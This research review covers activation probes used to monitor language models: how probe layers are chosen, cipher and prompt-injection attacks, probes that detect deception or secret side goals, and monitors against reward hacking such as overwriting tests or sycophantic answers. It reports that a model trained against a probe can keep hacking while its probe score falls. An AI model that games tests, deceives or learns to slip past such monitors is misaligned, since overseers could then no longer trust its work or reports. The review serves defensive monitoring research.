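*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) studies attacks in which customers fine-tune a provider's model to answer harmful requests written in cipher. Its probe reads the last token at layer 32 of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. Accuracy varied little across the middle of the network, where layer 32 was slightly better than the rest, and fell only at the very start and end. On three ciphers absent from its training data, the probe was 96.8% to 99.5% accurate.

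A flat accuracy curve across layers can mean that the property is easy to read at almost every layer, or that a probe can pass the test without detecting the property. In this case, the harmful training examples came from models that had learned ciphers, and the harmless ones came from models with ordinary fine-tuning. The benchmark had no harmless requests in cipher. A probe that only recognised enciphered text could therefore have scored well at any layer that represents whether text is enciphered.

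Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed that an easy test can mislead. Their probes are meant to detect instructions an attacker has planted in a document or email that an agent reads. The AUC on held-out training data was near 1.0 at most layers, so they used the layer closest to the middle among those within 0.005 of the best.

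The usual test compares moments just after an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath got an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on this test without any activations, using seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. They then compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation that had no injection. The standard probes' median AUC over six models fell from 0.99 to 0.87, and at the default threshold the probes raised false alarms on 80% of the clean cases.

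Adding matched clean cases and harmless lookalikes to the training data and using a somewhat better classifier raised the AUC to 0.98 and cut those false alarms to 17%. The better classifier alone, trained on the original data, reached 0.92. A sweep over layers could not have found this problem, because nearly every layer had passed the original test.

When many layers perform about equally well, small changes in the training data can lead to a very different choice of layer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on eight overlapping subsets of the same prompts. Any two subsets shared six of their seven groups of prompts, yet the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. Using one fixed layer per model gave similar results.

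*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. All the probes in the paper read one fixed layer, described only as "from the middle of the model".

Kramár and colleagues put far more effort into how to combine token scores than into the choice of layer. A probe that averages its scores over a very long prompt can miss a harmful request that takes up only a few lines. One of their new designs uses the highest token score instead. If one token in 1,000 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01 but the maximum is 10. They also found that probes of the same design varied a lot when trained from different random starting points, and that picking the best of many on validation data improved results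 on test data. A layer sweep with one training run per layer could therefore favor a layer only because its probe had a lucky starting point.

Less is public about which layers Anthropic uses. Kale and Vishwanath note that the company runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic. That system joins the activations of several layers into one long vector, applies a linear probe to it, and updates the score as text arrives.

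### Reading several layers at once

A probe that reads several layers removes the need to guess which one is best. It could also detect a property that the model represents at different depths in different situations.

The gain from averaging depends on how much the layers' errors overlap. Suppose a developer trains a probe at each of six layers. If each probe's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of the six scores has an error variance of

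$$\frac{1 + 5\rho}{6}$$

If six probes have equal error variance, averaging them reduces that variance to 0.17 of a single probe's when their errors are independent, but only to 0.83 when each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, so six probes are then hardly better than one. High correlations are likely because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, and probes trained on the same examples can learn the same shortcut.

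Hollinsworth and colleagues built probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, using 163,016 labelled transcripts. Every probe had access to six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the network's depth. The simplest design averages linear probes on separate layers, leaving out those that fitted the training data poorly. The most complex is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers.

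One way to check an agent is to insert a question after each action, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for, and compare the probe's score when the answer is "No" with its score when the answer is "Yes". This helps with decisions made in late layers, because the action is already in the text when the question is asked and the model processes it again from the first layer.

The probes did well on data unlike their training set. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a second goal, the best probes reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a similar test, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

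It is unclear how much the extra layers contributed. All four probe designs used the same six layers, so comparing the designs does not show how well one good layer would have done. Part of the success came from the amount of training data, since performance on SHADE-Arena improved as the training set grew. A fair test would compare six layers with the best single layer on new kinds of deception, keeping the data, tokens and classifier the same.

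### Whether the reading survives further training

Developers keep training their models, and a probe fitted to last month's version may not suit this month's. If training changes the activation from $h$ to $h'$, the score of a linear probe with weights $w$ changes by

$$w \cdot (h' - h)$$

Moving an activation at right angles to $w$ does not change its score, however far it moves. With $w = (1, 0)$, an activation that moves from (2, 0) to (2, 5) keeps its score of 2.

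Tsatsos measured how well probes still work after a large change to the model. He trained each probe on one of four base models, which had been trained only to predict the next word in general text. He then applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning and one trained to follow instructions. He also found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors.

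The AUC of the transferred probes changed by only –0.011 to +0.027 on the kind of prompts they had trained on, and by –0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set. Geometry partly explains why these changes were small. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the distance between their centres after a rotation by an angle $\theta$, or 87% for 30 degrees. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, that rotation would lower the old probe's AUC from 0.92 to 0.89.

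The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation on the reasoning models, more than the predicted 82% to 86%, probably because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probes' weights.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay stable even when the alarm threshold is no longer right. The probes raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous in the base models, and on 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. A developer who reuses a probe on a new model needs to reset its threshold, even if the AUC is stable.

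The rotation appeared at every layer, but Tsatsos tested transfer only at the layers chosen for the probes. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with their later versions across layers, using probes on their activations to classify German texts as written by a person or an AI. When Laubrock applied the probes from one version to the other, the results suggested that the activations at the tokens of the text itself had changed little.

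Laubrock found that the later training changed activations more at the end of the prompt, where many safety probes read them, than at the text's own tokens. In three model families, the CKA similarity between the activations before and after that training was 0.97 to 0.999 at the text's own tokens. At the position where the model gives its answer, the medians were between 0.65 and 0.85. CKA runs high with so few texts, so the difference between the positions is more reliable than the values near 1. In Gemma 3, even the activations at the text's own tokens changed noticeably, most in the middle layers, where developers often place probes.

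The same experiments show that a probe can stay accurate while the model's behaviour changes. Laubrock also asked the models directly who had written each text and scored their answers by $d'$, which is 0 for a model that cannot tell the two apart and negative for one that ranks them the wrong way round. In Apertus, one of the models, $d'$ for summaries of textbook chapters fell from 0.43 to –0.04 after fine-tuning on example answers, although the model's representations still contained the information about who had written each text.

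To locate this change, Laubrock swapped activations between the two versions of Apertus at layer 16. The base model's $d'$ stayed at 0.43 when it was given the fine-tuned model's activations for the text, but fell to –0.42 when it was given those for the question that followed. A monitor on the text tokens at that layer could therefore have given nearly the same readings for both versions and missed the change.

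The weights responsible for the change were closer to the input than this might suggest. Placing the first eight of the fine-tuned model's 32 layers beneath the base model's upper layers lowered $d'$ to –0.50. This is lower than in the fine-tuned model, so combining the two models' layers also had some effect. Still, a developer cannot assume that fine-tuning changes how the model uses the monitored representations only through the layers above the monitor.

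A developer can check whether an old probe is still valid before relying on it, using the procedure in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). The procedure fits probes at every layer at least 40% of the way through the unmodified model, keeps those with an AUC of at least 0.95 on the training data, and tests them on held-out data. It then freezes the probes and scores them on the activations of each fine-tuned model.

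Another option is to train the probe on activations from several fine-tuned versions of the model, as *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs* does. Training then has to find a direction that works in all of them, and testing the probe on held-out versions shows whether the direction works in those too.

### Reading from a frozen copy

A developer can avoid the problem of changing activations by reading them from a copy of the model whose weights never change. The trained model writes a text $x$, the frozen copy processes that text, and the probe reads the copy:

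$$s = w\cdot h_\ell(x;\theta_{\text{ref}}) + b$$

The weights being trained, $\theta$, do not appear in this formula. Training can change the score only by changing what the model writes.

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, used this arrangement to train a model that writes practice problems for another model, the solver. They counted a problem as useful if the solver got it right in one to three of eight attempts. Measuring this directly is slow, since a single attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. They therefore had the solver attempt one batch of problems, trained a probe to predict the outcome from a frozen copy of the problem-writing model, and used the probe's score as the reward.

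The share of useful programming problems rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a solver with 3 billion parameters, and from 5.3% to 12.6% for one with 7 billion. Wolf and colleagues checked these results with real attempts by the solvers. However, a fixed reading may still be incomplete. When the reward came from a single probe, the problems collapsed onto one topic, and using the lowest score from several probes reduced the collapse.

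A frozen copy suits this task because difficulty is a property of the problem's text. It is less suitable for detecting what the trained model believes or intends. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two models that deny having a certain hidden goal, though one of them is lying. A probe on the models' own activations told the two apart with an AUC of 0.995 on transcripts with the same structure. A frozen copy would have to give the same denial the same score, whichever model wrote it.

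A frozen copy also takes more compute than an ordinary probe because it has to process every text again, while the probe uses activations the model has already computed.

### Monitors that act during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer can use a monitor's output to change the reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this as a way to stop reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings, where it could cheat by overwriting the tests for its code, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or filling a biography with invented facts.

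Their probes read the activations of the model being trained, not a frozen copy. They fitted a probe at each of layers 9, 18, 22, 27 and 35 of the 36-layer model and kept the one with the best validation AUC. For probes trained on general examples of deception, sycophancy and hallucination, the best layer was 22 for code, 27 for medical advice and 18 for biographies.

The training data affected both which layer worked best and how well the probe performed there. For medical advice, a probe trained on the model's own sycophantic answers in that setting did best at layer 18, with an AUC of 0.91. A probe trained on general examples of sycophancy did best at layer 27, with an AUC of only 0.65 on the same kind of answers.

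Training a model against a probe can lower the probe's score without removing the behaviour. In the coding setting, Wong and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for each flagged answer, and most runs still ended in reward hacking, whether a probe or another language model did the flagging.

Wong and colleagues improved the interventions by lowering the alarm threshold, replacing some hard problems with easier ones, and using a more capable language model as the judge. With probes, they also dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. In the medical setting, these changes reduced reward hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, whether the monitor was the probe or the judge. In the biography setting, the judge reduced it by 86 percentage points and the probe by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of the invented biographies in earlier tests,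 but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack.

No method completely removed reward hacking without reducing performance, and all the results come from one small model. A monitor's accuracy before training also poorly predicted how well it would work during training. Choosing a layer by its validation score has the same weakness, because the scores are measured on the model before reinforcement learning begins.
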